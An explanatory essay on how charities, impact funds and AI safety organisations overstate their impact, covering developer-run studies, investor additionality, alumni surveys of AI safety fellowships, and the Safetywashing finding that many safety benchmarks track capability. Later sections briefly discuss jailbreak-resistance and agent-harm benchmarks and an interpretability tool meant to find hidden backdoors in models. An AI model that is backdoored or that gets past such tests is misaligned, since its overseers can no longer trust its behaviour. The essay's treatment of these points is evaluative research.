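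Wolf's team took 169 reading and maths studies, going back to 1984, from the What Works Clearinghouse, a collection that the US Department of Education keeps to help schools choose programmes. Each compared pupils who got a programme with pupils who didn't. The team classed 73 as developer studies, meaning that the programme's inventor or distributor, or one of their employees, took part in the study or hired someone else to do it. The other 96 were independent.

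On average, the benefits in the developer studies were 70% larger than in the independent ones. The gap remained after the team allowed for programme type, pupils' age and study size. Among the 18 programmes that had studies of both kinds, the developers' results were about 80% larger, which suggests that the gap isn't simply due to developers having better programmes.

Unpublished failures probably explain some of the difference. Wolf suspects that developers call failed trials "pilots" and don't publish them. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a programme that raises scores by 10 points on average. Because of luck and local conditions, the results are −8, −2, 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 18, 23 and 29. If the company publishes all ten, readers see an average of 10. If it drops the four weakest, they see an average of about 17, which is 1.7 times the true average, even though each published study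 reports its result accurately.

Nobody can count the trials that companies never published, so we can only guess how much of the gap they explain. Wolf's team could see other causes in the studies themselves. Some developers wrote their own tests that matched what the programme taught, and the gains often didn't appear on the ordinary tests that all pupils take. Others left some pupils out of their results. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled a study that dropped struggling pupils from the programme group when they didn't finish, but kept weak readers in the comparison group. The job-training charity could do the same by counting only people who complete the course.

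Wolf thinks there is some fraud, but that most developers believe in their products and want a study that shows them at their best. When she asked researchers at her talk whether the result surprised them, all said no. The result should still worry funders, because experts had selected the studies for quality and every one had a comparison group. A charity that shows its funders a proper controlled study has done more than most, but if it ran or commissioned the study itself, the reported effect may still be well above what an independent team would find.

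### Should charities study their own impact at all?

Ken Berger, a former head of the American rating agency Charity Navigator, and Caroline Fiennes, who directs the British consultancy Giving Evidence, argue that most charities should use impact research rather than produce it. A charity that needs good results to raise money is badly placed to look for poor ones, and few charities have the skills or enough participants for a sound study. Fiennes also suspects most of British charities' research goes unpublished, according to Devex's *Are development organizations failing to learn from failure*.

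The job-training example shows how much small studies can overstate results. Suppose 100 small charities run the same course, which causes 25 extra jobs per hundred trainees, and each compares 20 trainees with 20 similar people. Only about 38 of the charities would happen to get a statistically significant result, and they would report an average of about 40 extra jobs per hundred. If the rest kept quiet, as people tend to do with a disappointing study, donors would read 38 competent evaluations and overestimate the course's effect by about 60%. One large study by outsiders would cost less and give a more accurate estimate.

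Funders still need to know whether delivery works, as the dispensers show. GiveWell had to find out both whether treated water saves children's lives and whether people were treating their water. On the first question, Evidence Action had followed Berger and Fiennes's advice and relied on academics' randomised trials. It could never have measured the effect on deaths by itself, and GiveWell, which pools five such trials, still finds the answer uncertain. But no published trial could show how many families in Malawi were using the dispensers in 2023. The trials behind GiveWell's estimate had raised water treatment by 47 percentage points on average, so a programme that raises it by 11 can't claim the same effect on deaths.

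Others want charities to do more research. A writer for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argues that every organisation should help produce evidence of impact, through its own work and by supporting independent bodies such as 3ie, which funds evaluations of aid projects. This is reasonable advice for a large charity with a new idea, since someone has to run the first trial, but poor advice for a small charity repeating a method that others have already tested.

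Berger and Fiennes seem right about most charities, provided their advice covers only whether a method works. An organisation still has to collect some data on its own delivery, and quarterly visits help it find broken valves and idle promoters. The trouble began when the numbers from those visits also went to the funder as proof. The advice also assumes that relevant research exists. A charity that hands out chlorine can rely on trials, but a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers has nothing comparable, so its funders have only its own account of whether the method works and how well it is delivered.

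Small charities can't afford a $926,000 survey, but they don't need one. If the job-training charity spent the same 1.4% of its $200,000 grant on checking its results, it would have about $2,800. That might pay an outsider to make the follow-up calls, including calls to people who dropped out.

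## How impact funds claim changes they did not cause

Evidence Action's figures collapsed when outsiders repeated its surveys, but an impact fund's figures could mislead even if outsiders confirmed them. A fund may correctly report that its companies emit half as much carbon dioxide as the average company, but those companies may have emitted just as little before the fund bought their shares.

*Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes company impact, the change that a company's activities make in the world, from investor impact, the change that an investor makes in the company's impact. A fund must show investor impact before it can take credit for a change.

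### Two ways to cause change

Kölbel and colleagues write company impact as q × A, where A is how much the company does and q is the average good done by each unit. In their example, a manufacturer sells 10,000 solar panels a year, and each avoids three tonnes of carbon emissions over its life, for a total of 30,000 tonnes. An investor can increase that total by 3,000 tonnes either by supplying money that lets the company make 10% more panels, which raises A, or by persuading managers to recycle old panels so that each one avoids 10% more, which raises q. An investor who changes neither A nor q has no impact, even though the panels still avoid emissions.

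Supplying money helps only if the company couldn't have got it elsewhere. This is more likely to be true of small, young companies in countries with less developed financial markets. When a fund buys shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to whoever sold them, and the company gets nothing directly. Heavy buying could still push up the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money later, and heavy selling could lower a polluter's share price and make it more expensive for the polluter to raise money.

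In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculated how much divestment raises a firm's cost of capital. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth, and other investors readily buy the shares they sell, so shunning the dirtiest quarter of firms raises those firms' cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). On a $100 million project, that is $4,400 a year. The effect would become significant only if socially conscious investors held over 80% of the market.

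Other evidence points to a larger effect. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study in which firms with markedly worse environmental and social scores had expected returns 0.13 percentage points a month higher, so raising money cost them more. If that gap comes from investors avoiding such firms, then avoiding them has some effect. But the gap would be the combined result of many investors' choices, and a single fund could claim only a small part of it. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that a company's share price changed little when a large social index added or dropped it.

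There is better evidence that investors can change companies by pressing them to behave differently, but only investors who do so can claim this kind of impact. In five studies that Kölbel and colleagues reviewed, companies complied with between 18% and 60% of shareholders' requests. Some of those companies were probably planning the change already, so the rates overstate what the investors caused. In two of the studies, though, the companies' ratings from outside agencies improved afterwards.

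A fund that buys shares in firms that are already clean, without influencing how they operate, may change nothing. Suppose two funds of equal size each hold companies that emit 100 tonnes for every $1 million invested. One swaps its dirtier shares for the other's cleaner ones. Its figure falls to 50 tonnes and the other's rises to 150, but the companies emit as much as before. In a 2020 report on European funds, the think tank 2 Degrees Investing Initiative found managers presenting the gap between their portfolio and the market average as a real reduction in emissions, according to Sustainable Investor's *Impact Washing to Face Real World Check*.

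### What happened when the funds got more money

*Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, Review of Finance, 2023) tested whether American mutual funds that describe themselves as socially responsible change how firms behave. The researchers read the documents of 134 of these funds. All 134 said they picked well-behaved firms, and 108 (81%) also said they engaged with firms to improve their conduct.

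The researchers collected 18 measures of how firms behaved between 2010 and 2019. Seven were environmental, including the emissions that firms report to the Environmental Protection Agency. The rest covered workplace injuries, the make-up of boards and employees' reviews of their employers.

The funds did pick better firms. Companies in which they held a one-standard-deviation larger stake had emissions per dollar of sales that were 65 log points lower, or roughly half as high. These companies also had fewer serious injuries and more women on their boards. But the funds weren't drawn to companies that had recently improved, so a dirty firm that cleaned up its factories didn't attract them unless it became one of the best.

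To find out whether the funds also changed firms, the researchers needed a case where money reached the funds for reasons unrelated to the companies they held. They used the star ratings of Morningstar, an investment research company that gives funds one to five stars for past returns, adjusted for risk. Investors favour funds with more stars, and two funds with nearly identical returns can fall on either side of a cutoff.

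The researchers matched each responsible fund with up to three conventional funds of the same type and similar size. The conventional funds had received one star fewer, although their returns over three, five and ten years were within half a percentage point of the responsible fund's. After the ratings came out, the responsible funds had 22.9% more assets than their matches. Funds tend to spread new money across the shares they already hold, so the researchers could work out which companies had gained responsible owners because of a rating cutoff. They then checked whether those companies changed more than others.

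None of the 18 measures changed by more than chance could explain. Estimated emissions rose slightly, if anything. Women's share of board seats and three of the seven employee ratings rose a little, but none of these increases was statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. Without that correction, the chance of at least one false positive among 18 measures is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The main measures still hadn't changed after two or three years, and funds that promised to engage did no better than funds that didn't. The extra money also didn't lead to more shareholder proposals on environmental or social matters. Heath and colleagues cite another study that found such funds supported these proposals when they were unlikely to pass and opposed them when the funds' votes could decide the result.

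The test could reliably detect only changes in total emissions of about 18% or more, so it may have missed smaller ones. The increase in ownership was also tiny, since responsible funds held 0.27% of the average company and 22.9% more money would have raised that to about 0.33%. An investor who buys a fifth of a company and takes a seat on its board might achieve much more. But most of these funds own very small stakes in many companies and still promise to improve them, and Heath and colleagues found no evidence that they do. They conclude that the funds are impact washing but not greenwashing, since their portfolios are as clean as advertised.

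### Funds that may not even pick better firms

Some funds may not deliver the cleaner portfolio either. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, compared 187 funds that claim to support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals with 14,446 other funds (ESMA 2024). The goals are 17 aims for 2030, such as ending poverty. IPE reported that the 187 funds managed €74 billion in September 2023, three times as much as in 2020.

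ESMA checked how many of the companies in each fund had joined the UN Global Compact, whose members pledge to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The 187 funds did not hold a significantly larger share of members than the others. Their companies had somewhat lower emissions from their own operations, but more than 50% higher estimated emissions from suppliers and customers. The 15% of the funds that held government bonds did better on those, because they favoured countries that score higher on the UN goals.

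Membership of the Global Compact is a crude measure of doing good. A fund of young companies that had never joined would score badly however useful their products were. ESMA could match only 47% of holdings to a member, and it acknowledged there is no agreed method for judging such funds. Its study is better evidence that investors learn little from the label than that the funds do nothing.

Findlay and Moran (2018), in *Purpose-washing of impact investing funds*, looked for a similar gap between label and contents in a public database of impact funds. They checked whether each fund set out to do good and measured the results. They found cases of "purpose-washing", in which a fund presents itself as an impact investment but fails a strict version of this test. They found no "retrofitting", in which an older fund of another kind relabels itself as an impact fund.

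In *Fund names ESG related changes and their impact on investment flows* (2025), Amzallag, Brouwer and colleagues found that 1,834 EU funds, about 2.5% of the total, added a term related to environmental, social or governance (ESG) issues to their names between 2018 and 2024.

Findlay and Moran suggest that purpose-washing happens because fund managers want fees and promoters of impact investing want the field to look large. Even a fund that passes their test may have no investor impact, because it can intend to do good, measure carefully and still count results that would have happened without it.

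### What mandatory disclosure changed

Since March 2021, the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation has required managers to sort their own funds into three classes. Article 6 funds have no sustainability focus, Article 8 funds promote environmental or social features, and Article 9 funds have sustainable investment as their objective. National regulators can punish false claims. After the EU tightened the requirements in 2022, many managers downgraded their funds, and by 2023 only 3.2% of EU funds were still in Article 9.

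Kohl (2026), in *The Role of ESG Narratives and Mandatory ESG Fund Disclosure*, collected 450,000 fund factsheets and used an AI model to sort funds with sustainability themes into those that presented the theme only as a way to make money and those that stated impact as a goal in itself. Almost none stated such a goal in the early and mid-2010s, but about 17% did after the EU's disclosure rule. The shift was concentrated in versions of the funds sold inside the EU, which suggests that the rule caused it.

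Funds with an impact goal also moved towards companies with better ESG risk scores. Before the rule, they attracted less new money than other sustainability funds, but afterwards the gap almost disappeared.

Kohl also ran an experiment in which German private investors chose between funds with real money at stake. Some read that one green fund pursued sustainability to beat the market, while another combined a sustainability goal with a modest return. These investors were 20 percentage points less likely to prefer the second fund to a conventional one than investors who saw the same funds without the descriptions. Adding the EU labels narrowed this gap by about 6 points, because investors then expected more impact from the second fund. Only 73 people were in the group that saw the labels, so the size of this change is uncertain.

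The rule seems to have brought funds' claims closer to their holdings, but that is not evidence that their money changes companies. ESG risk scores measure how far environmental and social problems threaten a company's value, and a fund can improve its average score by changing which shares it holds. Heath and colleagues' results imply that a better portfolio score is not a sign that the companies in the portfolio improved.

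### Whose tonnes are they?

Some fund managers put a number on the good an investment does. Klaus Hagedorn of the 2 Degrees Investing Initiative told Sustainable Investor about claims that $5 million in a fund cuts emissions by 4,200 tons, equivalent to taking 1,900 cars off the road. An invented example shows what such a number leaves out.

A company insulates 25,000 homes a year, which cuts each home's carbon dioxide emissions by two tonnes a year, or 50,000 tonnes in total. An impact fund that owns 20% of the company reports 20% of the total, or 10,000 tonnes. But 40% of the customers would have hired another firm to do the same work, so the company's impact is only 30,000 tonnes. The fund's impact depends on how many homes the company would have insulated without the fund's investment.

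| What would have happened without the fund | Homes insulated | Fund's impact (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Another investor would have held the same shares | 25,000 | 0 |
| Others would have supplied most of the money | 22,500 | 3,000 |
| The company would have closed | 0 | 30,000 |

In the middle row, the fund paid for 2,500 extra homes. That is 5,000 tonnes, or 3,000 excluding customers who would have gone elsewhere. The fund's report of 10,000 tonnes is wrong in all three rows, and too low in the last. Reporting by ownership share stops several investors from each claiming the total, but it doesn't measure what any of them caused.

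The fund can't observe which row it is in, but it can estimate the odds. If it gives the rows chances of 70%, 25% and 5%, its expected impact is 0.25 × 3,000 + 0.05 × 30,000 = 2,250 tonnes. Two-thirds of that comes from the 5% chance that it saved the company. An AI safety grantmaker that pays a fifth of a research group's budget has the same problem. It could list all the group's papers, or a fifth of them, and its backers still wouldn't know whether another funder would have paid instead.

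### Investors who can make a difference

Defenders of impact investing can reply that most of this criticism concerns listed shares. A private fund that gives a small company new money has a stronger claim to have caused a change, especially if it accepts a lower return than other investors would. Berk and van Binsbergen support this part of the case. Plenty of investors will fund a project that looks profitable, but one that can't pay a market return needs somebody willing to take less.

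In *Making a return or making an impact?*, a report for the Financial Inclusion Centre, McAteer and Lappin (2024) propose using the term "social impact" only for finance that forgoes market returns, and not where governments take on the investor's risk.

Kohl's data on private impact funds offer some support. Of 164 funds on a widely used industry list, only 43 (26%) accepted returns below the market rate, whereas in 2012 the list was split roughly evenly. The other 121 aimed for at least the market rate and mostly met their financial targets. They made similar promises about impact to the 43 but reported much less of it. The table gives the median impact reported per year for each $1 million managed.

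| | Funds accepting lower returns | Funds seeking market returns |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs created | 38.3 | 7.7 |
| Tonnes of carbon emissions avoided | 1,569 | 499 |
| Affordable homes developed | 12.1 | 1.1 |

The funds reported these figures themselves, without subtracting what would have happened anyway. Funds also count results differently. A fund that lends a tenth of the cost of a housing project and counts every home will look ten times as effective as one that counts only its share. If funds that accept lower returns more often supply a small share of a big project, part of the gap comes from how results are counted. Funds with polished reports may also measure their results poorly. ImpactAlpha's *Style or substance?* describes an AI-assisted review of 90 impact funds, in which about a third looked credible at first reading but scored far lower on how rigorously they measured results.

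Accepting a lower return doesn't prove additionality. Suppose a foundation lends the insulation company $1 million at 3% when a bank would have lent it at 8%. The foundation gives up $50,000 a year, and if the company would have done the same work with the bank's money, only its owners benefit. A fund that wants a full return can be additional if it assesses and funds a sound company that local banks ignore.

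Kölbel and colleagues found that researchers had studied the main links in this chain separately, such as whether easier financing helps small companies grow, but had not yet tested the whole chain from investor to result. The case for private impact funds is therefore plausible but largely untested. A fund could strengthen its case by recording, before it invests, which banks and investors had turned the company down, what terms others had offered and what the company would do without the money. Written refusals from banks would be stronger evidence than the founder's word, since a founder who wants the fund's money has a reason to say that nobody else would provide it.

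## What AI safety organisations tell funders and what supports it

An impact fund can ask a company which banks refused to lend to it. AI safety organisations seldom have comparable written evidence, and most of what they tell funders about their effects comes from their own alumni, staff and researchers. The evidence a claim needs depends on whether the claim is about people, the use of the organisation's work, or a future disaster.

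### People, uptake and risk

Placement claims count the people who went on to AI safety jobs. LASR Labs, a programme whose teams each write an academic paper, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. To show what effect it had, LASR would have to know how many similar people found such jobs without it, and whom the employers would otherwise have hired. Suppose 45 of a fellowship's 60 fellows get AI safety jobs, and 30 of them would have got those jobs anyway, so the fellowship changed 15 careers. If employers would have filled 10 of those 15 posts with equally good people, the field gained five researchers, though the fellowship can truthfully report a 75% placement rate.

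Uptake claims are about other institutions using an organisation's work. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports that its course material reaches more than 550 students a year through specialised training groups, and that universities reuse it each semester. Repeat use is better evidence than downloads, because course organisers have tried the material and could have switched. But without it they would presumably have taught something else, so students gained only the difference between the two courses.

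Claims about influencing governments need the same comparison. If a think tank recommends five measures and three appear in a law, two of them may already have been in a draft written before the recommendations, and officials may have heard the third from other groups first. Successive drafts of the law or the officials' account would be better evidence than a list of matching recommendations.

Even when a lab does adopt a safety organisation's work, the adoption may do no good. BBQ, a test of social bias in language models, has one set of questions that leave the answer open and another that supply it. The second set was meant only as a contrast to the first. *Safetywashing* reports that Google DeepMind used the second set as a safety measure, although scores on it mostly reflect how capable a model is. BBQ's developers could still truthfully tell a funder that a leading lab had adopted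 their work.

Researchers also claim that their work will reduce the risk of catastrophe through several later steps. In a survey of alumni of MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship, one described a plan that starts with learning to break neural networks into parts. This would let interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) "get started properly". Interpretability would then let the theory of agents get started properly, and that theory would do the same for alignment research (which aims to make AI systems do what people intend). Funders can't observe the result of the last step in time to decide on a grant, but they can ask for evidence on the first step and reasons to believe the others will follow.

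### What 17 talent programmes publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety examined how 17 talent programmes measure their impact and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The programmes included MATS, LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, the Talos Fellowship and Anthropic's fellows programme. The specialist used AI to search for the programmes' claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

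| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures set before a cohort ran | 0 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that discussed what would have happened without it had only asked its participants. Most could instead have followed up the applicants they narrowly rejected. According to the auditor, all 17 programmes score applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, although BlueDot made offers to 342 of 450 applicants for one 2022 course.

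The auditor found some of the best figures in the least careful documents. LASR's 90% appeared only in recruitment posts. Talos, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, gave its 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in a donation appeal. In its appeal for 2026, Talos tells donors that €20,000 pays for a six-month junior placement, so a donor would want to know whether the 58 include people whose jobs Talos paid for. BlueDot, which had raised $35 million, said that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or give the number of graduates. Several organisations gave different figures in different places. The auditor named none of them and was sure there was no malice, having seen the same thing happen at a large organisation that kept updating its evidence.

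The auditor counted at least $70 million in funding for such programmes. Kairos, which runs several of them, had just raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

The audit covers only what programmes make public, and funders may see more. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, responded by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes the response rate, an estimate for the people who didn't reply, the full cost per outcome and caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort. MATS staff say Coefficient Giving has evaluated MATS too, but it has not published the results.

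Funders don't seem to get consistent evidence. In a review of its grants to career programmes, including many outside AI safety, Coefficient Giving wrote that applicants monitor their outcomes in widely different ways and that it was considering clearer standards. It also estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit, but called this figure early and uncertain. If the estimate relies on applicants' own outcome data, any overstatement in that data will affect it too.

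### Asking alumni what they owe to the programme

The auditor called MATS one of the most transparent programmes, so its survey is a fair test of what this kind of evidence can show. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes (46%) responded. Of these, 78% said they were working on AI alignment or control, in a job or internship or as independent researchers.

A response rate of 46% means that about 157 alumni could have answered. Of the 72 who did, 56 were doing alignment work. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to fill in a form about it, and there is a small hint of this in a correction to the report. Three alumni said they were working to make AI more capable, but two of them had answered too late for the main figures. MATS replied that counting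 those two would be misleading because several others had also answered late.

Another 78% in the survey has had more attention. That share of respondents said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The two words cover very different cases. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" a 75% chance. If 60 of the 78 points were "possibly", MATS would account for the publications of about 26% of respondents:

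0.60 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.75 ≈ 0.26

If 60 points were "probably", the result would be about 49%. The published figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, and reporting the two answers separately would be easy. The publications also varied in weight, and the most common type was a post on LessWrong, an online forum.

The survey also showed that 30% of alumni would have joined MATS without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The auditor thought this might be the most significant finding. People who would do a research fellowship unpaid are very committed, and committed people are the most likely to enter the field without help. MATS may therefore be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as its effect on them. It has since become very selective, making about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme.

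The 30% figure suggests a selection effect but can't measure one. Medical students pay for their training, yet few would become doctors without it. Similarly, some alumni may have been willing to attend MATS unpaid because it offered mentors they could not have found elsewhere.

MATS's newer survey was answered by 123 alumni in 2025. MATS warns that the respondents are mostly engaged and successful alumni, and it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Alumni credited MATS with stronger résumés, professional connections and references a total of 75 times, and with better research or technical skills 32 times. Unlike better skills, a stronger résumé may only help one person get a job instead of another, without adding to what the field can do.

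Programmes also share alumni. One respondent told MATS that Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". AI Safety Camp, which brings beginners together in project teams for a few weeks, lists two founders and four employees of Apollo among its successful alumni. Both programmes could be right if the founders needed both, but a funder who adds up the two reports will count Apollo twice. Another researcher described attending AI Safety Camp, taking the introductory AI safety course at the same time and then joining two MATS programmes. That researcher could appear in the placement figures of three organisations.

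### What remains after a closer look

The number of people who work in AI safety after taking a course can overstate the course's effect, because some already worked in the field or planned to. For *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot Impact looked up all 342 people it had offered places on an online course. By 2024, 123 of them (36%) were working on AI safety more or less full time. But 18 had been doing so before the course, and another 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The remaining 20 had shown no such interest.

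At roughly £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £1,220 for each of the 123 alumni in AI safety and £7,500 for each of the 20. BlueDot's staff wrote that "most of" the 20 would not be in the field without the course, but their conclusion counts all 20. They also credit the course with speeding up the other 85, based on those alumni's survey answers.

AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 programmes to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. For its *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, the consultancy Arb Research traced the publications of 101 people from three online camps. It found that 21 had first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp projects. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, it counted eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

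Arb also surveyed participants. Of the 24 who answered, four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them started in alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate among all 249 participants would be 1.6%. Arb thought a rate of 5–10% most likely, with 70% confidence. Using costs of $60,000 to $300,000 for a camp of 100 people, it estimated a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. At the 1.6% rate, that would be about $37,000 to $187,000.

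AI Safety Camp reported the result to potential donors as about $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. That range comes from Arb's own summary, but it omits the lowest and highest of the four estimates. None of the estimates uses a comparison group, and the field was growing fast, so the eight may include people who would have started publishing anyway. Arb disclosed that two of its directors were alumni of the camp, and it named one of them as a typical researcher among the few survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. The lead investigator, who worked independently of the two directors, had expected almost all participants to be heading into AI safety already and was surprised to find clear exceptions.

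### The programmes' replies

MATS staff responded to the audit that their main goal is to speed up talented people's careers, and that it isn't essential for fellows to owe their jobs entirely to MATS. If ten fellows would each have found the same job six months later without MATS, the programme gave the field five extra years of work, which matters more to someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years. A placement rate doesn't measure this gain, because all ten would eventually have had jobs either way. The better measure is how soon fellows find a first job compared with similar people outside the programme. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

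MATS staff also objected to the auditor's remark that the best-funded programmes seemed to share the least. They thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, while better-funded programmes had little reason to. This fits the camp's appeal, in which the organisers wrote that they were running out of money to live on and would have to move on without new funding. If MATS staff are right, the camp may be no more candid by nature than the others, and well-funded programmes got their money without having to publish this sort of evidence, so they were under no pressure to collect it.

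Others argued that a placement rate can understate a programme's value, because choosing good people from thousands of applicants saves employers work, and that some of what looks like a selection effect may be a service to employers. The auditor agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost to find the same person. The auditor found only one organisation that came close to this question. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, noted that in 15 placements the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the candidate.

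MATS staff also raised a harder problem. Talent programmes aim to lower the risk of catastrophe, but nobody can observe yet whether they have, and measures of nearer-term outcomes may mislead. Researchers still disagree about whether training models on human ratings, one of the field's best-known techniques, has made AI safer or merely more useful. Placing a hundred people in such work could be a success or a mistake, so the value of a placement depends on whether the claims made for the research are true.

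### Does a safety score measure safety?

When a research group can't measure risk, it often reports a benchmark score. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and eleven colleagues, tests what such scores measure. The paper uses the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. Principal component analysis combined each model's 12 scores into a single capability score, using the weighted mix on which the models differed most. This mix accounted for 71% of the variation between them.

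They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, turning scores round where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and measured how well the rankings agreed. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the rank correlation (without ties) is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If two rankings of five models differ only in that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A value near 1 means that more capable models nearly always score as safer, and a negative value means they tend to score as less safe. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is above that level looks much like another capability test. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

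| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises what people consider right and wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
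| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to extract harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The negative figures mean that sycophancy and dangerous knowledge got worse as models became more capable, so a reduction in either is harder to mistake for general progress.

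The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject being measured. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, is the sum of a penalty for poor calibration and a penalty that shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and its confidence is always 60%. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another is right 95% of the time and its confidence is always 85%, which gives 0.10² + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06. The second model's score is about four times better, although only the first model is well calibrated. Across the language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration alone correlated at only 20.1%.

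A project can still use such a benchmark well if the team applies its technique to one model and compares the scores before and after, which removes the effect of scale. Ren and colleagues accept this but point out that researchers have gradually stopped using such controls before, once a benchmark became popular. With 26 models, chance can move a correlation by about 0.2 either way, so the figures near the 40% line are uncertain, while those above 75% are not in much doubt. Ren and colleagues also suggest that applicants present capability work as safety work to please grantmakers. That is plausible, but they didn't examine any grant applications.

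Later studies have found more problems with benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in 2025 and recommended eight design improvements, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of claims about AI capabilities. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks that researchers already knew how to look for, and 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates.

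A pass rate doesn't measure how often a situation arises or how much harm it does. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Since hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations, the model would let through about one self-harm request and seven hateful requests in every 100,000 queries. The refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points, but the number of requests let through differs about sixfold. This comparison doesn't account for how much harm each kind of request does.

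Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' behaviour and labels each as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest, scored as the safest on AgentHarm, and it was also the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. A model too weak to finish a harmful task will look safe on a test like AgentHarm.

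Wang and colleagues also found that results from a small group of models can disappear when more models are tested. One R-Judge measure had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across their first nine models, but 0.16 across 20. Grantees who report whether a new benchmark correlates with capability should therefore say how many models they tested.

Work aimed at safety can still achieve something that scale does not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, cites training specifically for safe behaviour that reduced agents' vulnerability much more than would be expected from general improvement. Funders need research claims to include this comparison.

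### Reasons that come before the work and reasons that come after

Much AI safety research has no benchmark, and the case for it depends on a chain of steps, like the alumnus's plan for interpretability. If a chain has five independent steps and each has a 70% chance of working, the whole chain works only 17% of the time. A funder may still reasonably pay for a 17% chance of preventing a catastrophe, so a long chain is not in itself a reason to reject a project. But a clever person can choose almost any project first and then construct a chain from it to a safer world.

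Ren and colleagues give evidence that such arguments are poor guides. They set out convincing-sounding reasons both for and against treating various research areas as distinct from capability work. For robustness, which means resisting inputs designed to make a model fail, the same arguments apply to older tests based on tricky sentences and to newer tests that use jailbreaks. But the older tests correlated strongly with capability, at 81.5% for one of them, while the jailbreak tests had weak or negative correlations.

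Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research, which is more than their data can support. They tested only areas with established benchmarks and left out research on making models' workings transparent and on detecting hidden backdoors. A high correlation shows that a benchmark fails to isolate a safety property, but the theorists may still have been right to worry about that property. If grantmakers funded only work on properties that benchmarks can isolate today, they would neglect failures that may appear only in more capable systems.

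A funder can check whether the chain influenced the work. A team that began with a safety problem should be able to name projects it dropped because they didn't fit, and its early proposals should contain the same argument as its final report. Suppose an interpretability team predicts, before it starts, that within a year its tool will find hidden backdoors in eight out of ten test models, where ordinary testing finds two. If the tool finds only two, the first link has failed, and the team should be able to say what it will do differently. If the team instead offers a new route to safety that requires no change to its plans, the original chain was probably never the reason for the work.

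A safety rationale added after the work is done can still be true. A team might develop a method for making models cheaper to run and later discover that it also helps with monitoring them. The discovery is useful, and a safety funder might well pay for the next stage. But if the team would have done the original work without the funder's grant, the funder can't credit the discovery to that grant.

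## Independent charity evaluators and whether AI safety could have one

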